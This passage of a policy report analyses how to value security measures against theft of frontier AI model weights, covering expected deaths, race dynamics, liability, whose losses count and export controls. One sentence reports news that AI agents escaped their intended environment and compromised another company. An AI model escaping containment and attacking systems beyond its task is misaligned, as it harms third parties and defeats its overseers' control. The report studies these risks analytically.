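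For weight theft, the analyst should use Jones's method of valuing risk but not his budgets. Some of his optimal budgets are zero because general safety spending would remove too little risk per dollar, not because a small risk is harmless. A particular security measure has its own cost and effect on the chance of theft, so it may be worth buying even when the best general budget is zero. It may also be a bad purchase when that budget is 15.8%, if theft contributes very little to the total risk.

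### The running example: 1,000 expected deaths

In the invented example, the theft raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by 1 in 100,000:

1/100,000 × 100,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths

1,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

The increase covers everything that follows from the theft, including effects on the race that outlast the nine-month head start, so the analyst does not multiply it by 0.75. The analyst could reach 1 in 100,000 by multiplying three probabilities: a 1 in 10 chance that the weights reach a state able to use them to catch up, a 1 in 10 chance that the narrower gap then makes either side much less careful, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lost care causes the catastrophe. All three numbers are made up, and an analyst could defend values ten times higher or lower for any of them.

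If the race harm is $13 billion per theft, the $200 million measure has a yearly benefit of $260 million (0.02 × $13 billion), enough to justify its cost at a disproportion factor of 1. Misuse alone gave a benefit of $19.5 million, so the measure is justified only if the race harm is counted. The race harm is larger because the event would kill 100 times as many people, even though its assumed probability is only a tenth of the yearly probability in the misuse example. Together the two harms bring H to about $14 billion.

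Spread over the world's population, 1,000 expected deaths are a risk of about 1 in 8 million per person, which is still small enough for the VSL to apply. If the event killed everyone, the same 1 in 100,000 chance would mean about 80,000 expected deaths and a harm of roughly $1 trillion. A reader could question the probability more easily than the dollar figure.

The benefit is smaller if the measure mainly stops criminals. If 10% of all thefts benefited a state able to catch up, but only 2.5% of the prevented thefts did, the yearly benefit from avoiding a faster race would be $65 million instead of $260 million, and the measure would fail at a factor of 1.

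### Could a theft make the world safer?

All of this assumes that a narrower lead is more dangerous. Theft almost certainly increases the harm from misuse, because giving criminals a better tool does not make anyone safer. For a race between states, serious researchers disagree about whether the $13 billion should be positive or negative.

Ding doubts that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. He quotes a passage from Armstrong and colleagues in which adding more teams can reduce the danger, but that passage is about the number of competitors when each knows only its own capability, not the size of the lead. In the same model, a larger lead makes the leader safer. The passage is therefore weak support for his doubt, but other research supports it better.

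In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only after catching up, so a theft that closed the gap would add danger. If the states are highly hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it is willing to cut corners to get ahead. Catching up removes its need to take that risk, which reduces the danger to both states. A reader who considers the United States and China bitter rivals a few months apart could therefore conclude that a theft would reduce the danger.

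Another argument is that parity limits the concentration of power. A single company or government with a long lead might use it to dominate everyone else, including its own citizens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. It rates the risk of lasting authoritarian control as high if the United States races to control AI development alone, and as medium if rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. It rates the risk of war as high in both cases, so by these ratings, parity through deterrence would reduce the risk of authoritarian control but not the risk of war.

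That kind of deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are building. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for governments to monitor and sabotage each other's progress. An SL5 facility could undermine that balance.

Models of the race disagree about whether it helps for competitors to see each other's capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more information generally raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high, because teams that learn they are close take more risks. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows every team's capability. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their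 newest capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because teams in the first model choose their level of care once, while firms in the second can watch each other and retaliate. Real laboratories keep adjusting their plans for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point.

Theft is a poor way to get that visibility, though, because only the thief gains any. Deterrence requires the leader to know that its rival has caught up, and a state that stole the weights would want to hide that. In its July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its military. A stolen model would be just as easy to keep secret. Spies can also watch a rival's progress without copying a terabyte-sized file, so limiting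 outgoing bandwidth could protect the weights while preserving most of the visibility.

The case against parity is that a thief gets the capability without the safeguards, and that both sides then speed up. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, cites several signs that they take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a test by CAISI, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The test results measure how well models refuse malicious requests, and are much weaker evidence of whether a laboratory would test a powerful system properly before giving it control of something important.

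Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, writes that American developers often justify racing by saying they will use their lead to work on safety when the technology becomes dangerous. If a rival stole an AI system that could do research better than people, the developers would have no lead left. In one pattern of play in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm in front similarly races to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then stops until safety or its rival catches up. A theft would end that pause early. If the two firms were then only slightly past the threshold, both would keep waiting, but if they were far past it, both would race.

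Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that rivals can sometimes reduce the danger through a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the prize for being first is large, such a pact works only if the gap between the two countries is in a middle range. A country that steals the technology promises nothing in return, and the leader can no longer offer that technology in exchange for restraint. Depending on how large the gap was beforehand, a theft could move the two countries into or out of the range where a pact is possible.

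### What the evidence supports

Nobody has observed how states behave after the theft of a frontier model, so the evidence is indirect. The most relevant evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when American developers were several months ahead of Chinese ones. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face. The Trump administration resisted a general slowdown, and Axios quoted the Treasury's explanation: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

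These events fit the claim that a close rival discourages caution, at least among governments, but they do not prove it, because an official who opposes regulation might mention China whether the lead was four months or two years. The events also raise the possibility that a theft would change little, because the government already considered the gap too small for a pause.

A theft by a hostile state seems more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it. The benefits that people expect from parity mostly depend on openness, mutual knowledge or an agreement, and a secret theft provides none of these. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a plausible case in which the danger falls, and no evidence rules it out, so presenting $13 billion as a settled cost would overstate what is known.

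### Reporting a benefit that might be negative

The analyst should start by listing the value of stopping criminals and terrorists separately from the value of stopping a rival state. Nobody disputes that stopping criminals and terrorists is beneficial, but the range for stopping a rival state should extend below zero. If the analyst gives only the total, a reader who rejects the theory of the race cannot tell how much of the benefit to remove.

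It also helps to calculate how confident a decision-maker must be that theft is harmful. Suppose the theft either raises the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 or lowers it by the same amount. If q is the probability that it raises the chance, the expected harm from the race is:

(q × $13 billion) − ((1 − q) × $13 billion) = (2q − 1) × $13 billion

| Probability that theft raises the danger (q) | Expected harm from the race | H including misuse | Yearly benefit of the measure |
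|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0.98 billion | $20 million |
| 70% | $5.2 billion | $6.2 billion | $124 million |
| 85% | $9.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $202 million |
| 100% | $13 billion | $14 billion | $280 million |

At a disproportion factor of 1, the $200 million measure passes only if the decision-maker is about 85% sure that theft makes the race more dangerous, but at a factor of 10 it passes if they think this is even slightly more likely than not. The choice of factor therefore matters more than further argument about deterrence, unless that argument could raise someone's confidence from 70% to 90%.

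The two effects need not be the same size. If a theft would raise the danger by 1 in 100,000 in the bad case but lower it by only 1 in 500,000 in the good case, the expected harm at a q of 70% would be $8.3 billion instead of $5.2 billion. The analyst should estimate each case separately and explain the conditions under which it would happen, such as how hostile the two states are and whether the leader would find out.

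A developer that left the race out of H because of the dispute would be assuming that the good and bad effects cancel exactly, and that assumption needs evidence. Under HSE's approach, whoever wants to avoid the spending must justify doing so, so the developer would have to show why an even chance is a better estimate than 70% or 85%. The running example keeps the full $13 billion, which assumes that the theft is certain to raise the danger.

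## Whose losses count: the developer, the country and the world

The $14 billion in the running example covers deaths anywhere in the world and leaves out everything the developer would lose. An analyst could reasonably choose otherwise on both points. Economists call the question of whose losses to count "standing". Given the same theft and probabilities, a developer looking after its own interests, a national regulator and an international body would reach very different totals because they count different people's losses.

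### What the developer loses

One way to value a stolen model is by what it would cost to make again. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a RAND researcher cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Both models date from 2023. If training costs had doubled every year from Gemini Ultra's level, a run in 2026 would cost about $1.6 billion.

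Replacement cost is a better measure of the owner's loss for a stolen car than for copied model weights. The developer still has its own copy of the weights, so the cost of replacing them mostly measures what the thief saved.

Lost profit is closer to what the developer loses. The analyst estimates the developer's profits over the head start with and without the theft, and takes the difference. Suppose the developer sells $20 billion of access a year, keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, and loses 10% of its sales for nine months to a rival running the stolen model. Its loss is $750 million ($20 billion × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.5). But the developer's loss is a poor measure of everyone else's losses. If a spy agency kept the copy to itself, the developer might lose almost no profit, even if the agency used the model to do enormous damage.

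Courts can also value a stolen trade secret by a reasonable royalty, the fee a willing buyer would have paid a willing owner for a license. This helps when nobody can trace the lost sales. For example, a 5% royalty on $10 billion of the thief's revenue would be $500 million. But no developer would license its weights to a ransomware gang or a hostile state, so this method gives no plausible figure for the most dangerous thieves.

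### Britain's estimate of intellectual property theft

Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks* (2025), a study for the British government, estimated that cyberattacks aimed at intellectual property cost the UK economy between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024, or 0.04% to 0.30% of GDP.

The researchers matched a commercial database of cyberattacks with the accounts of 3,570 British companies from 2014 to 2023. Of these companies, 78 had suffered a total of 95 malicious data breaches. The researchers compared each company's sales growth in the year of an attack with its growth in other years, allowing for conditions that affected all companies in a given year. Sales growth was about 2% lower in the year of an attack, but the difference was not statistically significant. For companies with turnover below £44 million the drop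 was 16% and statistically significant, but this result is based on only 18 attacks. Sales seemed to recover the following year.

To scale the result up to the whole economy, the researchers needed to know how common successful theft was. The database doesn't show whether the attackers stole what they were after, which is why the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest.

The data have two other weaknesses. The database doesn't separate stolen inventions from stolen personal data, so the researchers used every malicious breach as a stand-in for intellectual property theft. They also kept only active companies with complete accounts for all ten years, which would exclude any company that a theft had destroyed. DSIT warns against adding the result to its £14.7 billion estimate for cyberattacks in general.

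A frontier developer is large, but like the worst-hit small companies, it relies on a few valuable assets for most of its revenue. If it had $20 billion in yearly sales, a 2% shortfall would be $400 million and a 16% shortfall $3.2 billion.

An earlier British estimate, made by the Cabinet Office in 2011, put the yearly loss from intellectual property theft at £9.2 billion. It applied a probability of theft to the country's research spending and to the income from its intellectual property. Experts consulted by Alma Economics objected that the value of stolen property differs from the loss its theft causes. The owner may lose very little if the attacker never uses the stolen property.

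The same objection applies with more force to a company's market value. If investors value a developer at $500 billion, they are paying for the profits they expect from all its future models, and for its staff, customers and brand. Someone who copies one model takes none of these. A fall in the share price after a theft is better evidence, but it also reflects investors' fears about lawsuits and regulation. Facebook's shares fell 7% after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and the same percentage fall would take $35 billion off this developer's value. But research by Searle and Vivian, which Alma Economics cites, found that most thefts of intellectual property caused no abnormal movement in the victim's share price.

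### How much of the loss is a transfer

Other people gain some of what the developer loses. Suppose a customer pays the developer $100 for work that uses $40 of computing, then switches to a rival that runs the stolen model and charges $70 for the same work. The developer loses $60 of profit, but the rival gains $30 and the customer saves $30, so the three together are no poorer.

The real losses are the resources used in the break-in and the investigation, and the products that nobody develops because theft has made them less profitable. The loss from undeveloped products could be large. In a study that Alma Economics cites, the average targeted company lost about $31 million in patent value a year, compared with average yearly production of $155 million across all the companies studied. Other research has found that copying can push companies to innovate faster, so even the direction of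 theft's effect on innovation is uncertain.

This calculation also depends on whose gains and losses the analyst counts. If the analyst counts everyone in the world, the rival's $30 gain offsets part of the developer's loss, unless the analyst excludes gains from theft. If the analyst counts only the developer's country and the rival is foreign, the $30 is a loss to the country.

### Subtracting the developer's savings from the cost

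HSE subtracts a company's own avoided losses from the cost of a safety measure instead of counting them as benefits. It does this for any savings unrelated to health and safety that go to the duty-holder, the party that must take the precaution. For example, a factory that avoids an explosion also avoids rebuilding its plant, and that saving reduces the measure's net cost. Avoided evacuations and food bans still count as benefits.

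In the running example, a theft costs the developer $2 billion, which is another invented figure. The measure lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.02, so it saves the developer $40 million a year on average. The net cost falls from $200 million to $160 million, and the test requires the measure unless

$160 million > DF × 0.02 × H

At a disproportion factor of 1, the measure now breaks even when H is $8 billion instead of $10 billion. Adding the $2 billion to H and leaving the cost alone would give the same result. At a factor of 10, the two methods give very different answers, because the developer's $2 billion, as part of H, would count for $400 million a year (10 × 0.02 × $2 billion), twice the cost of the measure. The developer would have to buy it even if a theft hurt nobody else. That would be a strange use of a rule meant to protect people from risks that others create, since a company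 can normally decide how much of its own money to risk.

Subtracting the savings from the measure's cost can still change the decision. At a factor of 10, the $975 million of misuse harm justified spending up to $195 million a year, which is slightly less than the full cost but well above the net cost.

HSE's test is based on what the measure costs the developer, so it doesn't matter here how much of the $2 billion is a transfer. A government adding up the effects on everyone would subtract only the real loss. If three-quarters of the $2 billion went to other people, the saving would be $10 million a year.

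### Why the developer would spend too little

The developer would bear about an eighth of the roughly $16 billion of total harm from a theft. If it considered only its own losses, it would pay up to $40 million a year for the measure and would reject it at $200 million. The remaining benefit, about $280 million a year, would go to other people, an effect economists call an externality. Most of these other victims would never have dealt with the company, and many would live in countries where it has no office. Concern for the public or for its reputation may lead a developer to spend more than its own losses justify, but the extra amount would not necessarily be proportional to the harm.

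Liability could make the developer pay for other people's losses. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes two precedents that would help. Nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, so a developer whose poor security let a thief in might be liable for the harm the thief does. American courts also judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where the whole industry does less. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although going without one was common, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost.

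The larger obstacle is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer could raise $100 billion before going bankrupt. The event in the misuse example would kill one million people, a harm of $13 trillion, so victims would recover less than 1% of it. The effect on the company's incentives is just as small:

- Misuse: a 0.0075% chance of the event during the head start × $100 billion = $7.5 million
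- Race: a 0.001% chance of the catastrophe × $100 billion = $1 million

Even if courts always held the developer responsible, a theft would add only $8.5 million to the damages it could expect to pay, compared with about $14 billion of expected harm to others. The measure would reduce those expected damages by $170,000 a year. Liability works much better for ordinary cybercrime. If a leak led to $1.5 billion of ransomware losses, this developer could pay in full, so it would have a reason to prevent them.

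The nuclear industry has the same problem. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum the industry's insurance can cover. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm itself. Preventing catastrophic harms has to depend mostly on rules that require precautions in advance, and whoever writes those rules must decide which victims to count.

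### Standing in American regulation

American officials have argued about standing mainly in climate policy, because a ton of carbon dioxide does damage worldwide no matter who emits it. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from one additional ton. Federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Biden administration put the figure at $190 per ton (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025).

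That administration counted damage worldwide. If only a tenth of the damage fell on the United States, counting only American damage would cut the estimate from $190 to $19, and rules that were clearly worth their cost might no longer be worth it. The officials responsible for the estimates argued in 2021 that they could not practically separate the American share, that the available models badly underestimated it, and that a global figure would encourage other countries to cut their emissions.

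Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, sets the general rule. Its 2003 version tells agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report any effects abroad separately. The 2023 version kept that focus for many cases but allowed agencies to include foreigners abroad in the main analysis in others. According to OMB, these included cases where effects abroad were a useful proxy for American interests such as national security, where a global count might persuade other countries to do the same, and where legal obligations supported it. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* describes this as a recommendation to take a global point of view, which is somewhat stronger than the circular's wording.

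The 2003 version applies now. OMB reinstated it on February 12, 2025, when it rescinded the 2023 version, and OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change up to June 24, 2026.

For greenhouse gases, the Trump administration has gone further. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more, and to stop putting a money value on the damage unless a statute plainly requires one. The memorandum doesn't cover AI, but its main reason could also apply to weight theft. Clark objected to weighing "highly uncertain dollar figures" against costs that agencies can measure properly, and estimates of the harm from a stolen model are also highly uncertain.

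A federal agency that valued weight security today would therefore put American losses in its main analysis. Under the 2003 version, it could still report losses abroad if it listed them separately.

### The running example counted for one country

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 3 of the 75 expected deaths from misuse would be American, and the loss counted would be roughly $40 million instead of $975 million. Of the 1,000 expected deaths from a faster race, 42 would be American, accounting for about $550 million of the $13 billion. Counting only American deaths would therefore reduce H from about $14 billion to $0.59 billion.

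The assumption that deaths would be spread evenly is weak. A pathogen might do the most harm in countries with poor hospitals, while a war between the United States and a rival would kill a disproportionate number of Americans. The table shows how the American share of deaths affects the result, using the net cost of $160 million.

| Deaths counted | Harm given theft | Yearly benefit of the measure | Lowest factor that makes it compulsory |
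|---|---|---|---|
| All | $14 billion | $280 million | 0.6 |
| American, if a quarter of the total | $3.5 billion | $70 million | 2.3 |
| American, if a tenth of the total | $1.4 billion | $28 million | 5.7 |
| American, if 4.2% of the total | $0.59 billion | $12 million | 13.6 |

The measure passes without the disproportion factor if losses are counted worldwide. If only national losses are counted and deaths are spread evenly, it fails even at a factor of 10, the highest of HSE's rules of thumb. The choice of whom to count changes H by a factor of 24, more than the choice between the British and American values of life and the terrorism premium combined.

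A national analysis should also count only national costs. The 2023 circular noted that a company's costs from a rule ultimately fall on its owners, workers and customers, some of whom live abroad, and it called for agencies to treat foreigners consistently when counting costs and benefits. If foreigners bore 30% of the $160 million, a strictly American analysis would include $112 million. The measure would then need a factor of 9.5 instead of 13.6, so a regulator using a factor of 10 would require the measure.

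### Should foreign victims count?

The least controversial argument for counting foreign losses is that harm crosses borders. An epidemic that starts abroad can reach the United States within days, and a cyberattack on a foreign bank can spread to American ones. This justifies including harm that spreads from abroad in the estimate of American losses, but it doesn't justify counting foreign victims' losses for their own sake. The running example already includes such spread, because it divides the deaths among all countries wherever the attack begins.

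Reciprocity is a stronger argument for counting harm abroad. Suppose two countries each have a frontier developer, and that securing either developer costs $6 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm, half of it at home and half in the other country. A government that counts only its own people weighs a $6 billion cost against a $5 billion benefit and does nothing. If both governments reason this way, each country suffers $10 billion of harm. If both count harm in both countries, each pays $6 billion and suffers none of the harm, which leaves it $4 billion better off, but only if the other also acts.

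This works best between friendly countries. China is the other country with developers close to the frontier, and its government is unlikely to protect American lives in return, since it might steal the weights itself.

The moral argument for counting foreign losses is that a death matters equally wherever it happens. Opponents can accept this and still say that acting on it isn't a regulator's job. An agency has only the powers its statute grants, and legislatures usually write statutes to protect their own public. Officials also answer to voters, who can remove them for wasting money. Foreigners can't vote and normally don't share the cost.

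The argument from accountability is convincing when a government spends its citizens' taxes to help people abroad. It is weaker for weight theft, where the developer creates the danger, sells to customers around the world and pays for the precaution. Most people would say a chemical plant near a border can't ignore the families on the other side. A global count therefore seems right for a company deciding what it owes to the people its product might kill. The legal argument is harder to answer, and an agency whose statute covers only domestic harm has to follow that statute.

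### When domestic lives are enough

A government might not need to settle this dispute. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only American lives. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use published estimates to put the average American's risk of dying in such an event at about 1% over the next decade.

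They propose a set of measures, including better vaccines, disease monitoring and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
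2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If all of the benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

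Most of the inputs are conservative estimates, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in catastrophe risk is a judgment that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the present world that fit the evidence, and to judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. If their other figures stay the same, the measures pay for themselves only when the reduction is above about 0.06 points.

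Shulman and Thornley's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the security measure in the running example, which fails if only American deaths are counted and deaths are spread evenly. The main difference is that the running example assumes 100 million deaths, or about one person in 80, while Shulman and Thornley assume that more than half of humanity dies. If the theft raised the chance of a catastrophe that large by 1 in 100,000, about 1,800 Americans would die on average, a harm of $24 billion. The measure would then be worth nearly $480 million a year to the United States alone. It would still break even at a factor of 1 if the increase were only about 1 in 300,000.

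If a harm would kill a large part of humanity, the choice of whose losses to count hardly affects the decision, because a single large country already has enough at stake to justify acting. The choice matters most for smaller disasters and expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion program that would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At least on their cautious figures, the program would not be worth its cost to the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

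### The price of a death abroad

An analyst who counts foreigners still has to decide what value to put on their deaths. The running example uses $13 million for everyone. The usual alternative adjusts the value for income, because people with less money pay less to reduce a risk:

value abroad = American value × (income abroad ÷ American income)^e

The exponent e describes how quickly willingness to pay rises with income. If e is 1 and the average foreigner has a quarter of an American's income, a death abroad has a value of $3.25 million. H in the running example then falls from $14 billion to about $3.9 billion, and the measure becomes compulsory only at a factor of just over 2.

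The lower value makes sense when a poor country pays for its own safety measures, because spending $13 million per life saved would take money from food, schools and basic medicine that its people need more. Here an American developer pays instead of the people at risk, so the lower value would mainly let it spend less on protecting people because they are poor. The US Department of Transportation applies the same value to poor Americans as to the rest of the population.

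To be consistent, an analyst who makes the income adjustment also has to give extra weight to the gains and losses of people with low incomes, because a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The 2023 circular let agencies do this. If a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with a quarter of the income, the weight turns $3.25 million back into $13 million. An analyst who leaves out the weight is treating what the victims could afford to pay for safety as a measure of how much their deaths matter.

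## What governments do when national security is the benefit

If a frontier model is stolen, a government could lose some of its secrets, its allies' trust or its military advantage. Officials rarely put a money value on preventing these losses. Some assert that the benefit is large. Others set a level of protection for each category of asset, or consider the benefit when they write general rules but not when they make individual spending decisions.

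### A loss with no market price

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and left out the methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government before the announcement. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

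Nobody has reported a theft of the models involved. But if a state stole a model that could find such a weakness, it might use the model to rediscover what the companies are withholding. If the weakness affected message encryption, the state could eventually read messages it had recorded years earlier. Switching to the newer standards would protect future messages but not the recorded ones.

An analyst could price some of this harm, such as the cost of replacing vulnerable systems early or the losses from fraud. The exposed secrets are much harder to price. A government's negotiating position is valuable only while the other side doesn't know it, and the names of informants have no open-market price. The victim may also never learn which messages the thief has read.

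The available prices don't measure the harm to national security. Bitcoin fell sharply around the time of the announcement, but its price reflects investors' expectations for one asset that depends on cryptography. An intelligence agency's budget shows what a country spends on collecting other people's secrets, which could be far more or less than the harm from losing its own.

### Asserting the benefit: the 2025 rule on model weights

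In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new export controls on AI model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. BIS would normally refuse a license if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 favored countries and territories. Companies based in those places could hold the weights in most of the world without a license if they met security conditions.

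To justify the control, BIS called the potential risks from "even one case of diversion" extreme and gave the example of a terrorist organization gaining permanent access to everything an advanced model could do. It added that anyone can copy weights with basic computer technology and that a single leak would be hard to contain. These claims concern the size and probability of the harm, the two quantities the proportionality test requires, but BIS did not put a dollar value on the harm or estimate how much the control would reduce its probability.

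The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made the public case in the same way, calling it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

The rule was subject to cost-benefit review because the government had designated it a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866. BIS acknowledged that executive orders direct agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their rules, and that one of those orders emphasizes quantifying both. BIS may have given other officials an analysis that it did not publish, but in the part of the rule that deals with these requirements, it estimated only the paperwork burden. It expected companies to make 800 more submissions, which would take about 395 hours in total if each took 29.6 minutes, the estimate for a standard application.

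The exemptions that BIS did use concerned public participation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed it to skip the notice of a proposed rule, the comment period before adoption, and the delay before a rule takes effect. Because BIS did not have to publish a proposal, it also did not have to analyze the rule's effects on small businesses. It invited comments after the rule had taken effect.

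BIS still weighed costs and benefits, though it did not put numbers on them. It left open-weight models uncontrolled because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them currently outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. An analyst estimating H has to make the same comparison between what happens with the theft and what would happen without it.

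On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The rule formally remained in effect, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office later found that the non-enforcement instruction was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress.

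Replacing the 2025 rule proved difficult. Freifeld (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew a planned rule on chip exports in March 2026 without giving a reason. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips, again citing national security without giving a figure (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). On December 2, an investment newsletter reported that BIS had formally repealed the 2025 rule (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

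The threat the rule addressed had not gone away. The law firm Gibson Dunn expected the new administration to keep much of the framework for that reason, and in January 2025 its *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to prepare for the controls. The two administrations also claimed a similar benefit. The Biden White House defended the rule as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, and the Trump administration promised a simpler replacement that would ensure American dominance. If BIS had published an estimate of the harm the rule would avert, the new administration would have had to dispute it or explain why the cost was still too high. Without an estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether the government now thinks theft is less harmful, the rule less effective, or the cost to American companies greater.

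### Fixing protection by category

Britain's nuclear industry has to guard material that a terrorist could use in a bomb, and its regulator does not ask each site to put a price on the result. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) sets out a procedure that starts with the material:

1. The operator places its site in a category for theft, according to the quantity and form of the radioactive material it holds.
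2. The category determines the security outcome that the site must achieve.
3. The operator designs a system to achieve that outcome and tests it against a defined threat.
4. The regulator assesses the operator's security plan.

Nuclear material receives two classifications, one for the danger that a thief would use it to build a nuclear weapon and one for the danger that a thief would scatter it. Other radioactive material receives only the second because it is no use for a nuclear weapon.

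The design basis threat is a government description of the attackers a site must be able to withstand and what they can do. It includes insiders, whom the regulator regards as one of the most serious dangers. Officials review the description every year and revise it every three years. Operators can test their defenses with simulations, war games or exercises in which one team attacks the site and another defends it.

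Under what the regulator calls the graded approach, a site whose material could do more harm needs more layers of defense and a more rigorous analysis, while a low-category site may need only limited measures. Cost still matters, because the regulator expects operators to manage risks proportionately and tells its inspectors that spending on threat intelligence should reflect the threats a site faces and the possible effects of an incident. But officials made the main judgment about harm when they drew up the categories, and an operator cannot lower its category by arguing that protection is expensive.

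The public cannot examine that judgment because the regulator withheld the tables that define the theft categories, along with the other 12 annexes to its principles. The regulator has a good reason for secrecy, since an attacker could use the tables to find the most dangerous material that has relatively light protection. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the system from checking whether the boundaries between categories make sense.

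A regulator could grade model weights in a similar way, but it would need a good measure to use in place of the quantity of plutonium. BIS used the amount of computing that went into training, which it called a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. The threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, although both were leading models in 2025. Tests of hacking or biological ability would be closer to the harm the regulator is concerned about, but they cost more to run, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

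Categories for models would also go out of date faster. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, while the extra harm from stealing a model shrinks as open-weight models catch up. Further training or better tools can also make a model more dangerous after its developer has classified it. Nuclear operators already have to watch for changes in their stock that would alter a site's category, but an AI developer would have to watch other developers' models as well as its own. BIS dealt with part of this problem by exempting any closed model that an open-weight model had overtaken, which would have moved models out of the controlled category without a new rule.

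### Leaving wider consequences to the rule-makers

HSE uses "societal risk" for the danger that one event will kill many people. "Societal concern" is broader and includes dread, special worry about victims such as children, and the loss of public trust in companies and regulators after an accident. *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives the Ladbroke Grove rail crash as an example. The crash led to a public inquiry, damaged confidence in the rail industry and its regulator, and took money and staff from HSE itself.

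When a company compares the cost of a measure with its benefit, HSE normally expects it to include the risk to the most exposed individuals and societal risk, but not the rest of societal concern. Officials consider the wider consequences when they write regulations. The guidance allows exceptions in "certain, well defined circumstances", and HSE promises to tell companies in its regulations or guidance when they should include other concerns.

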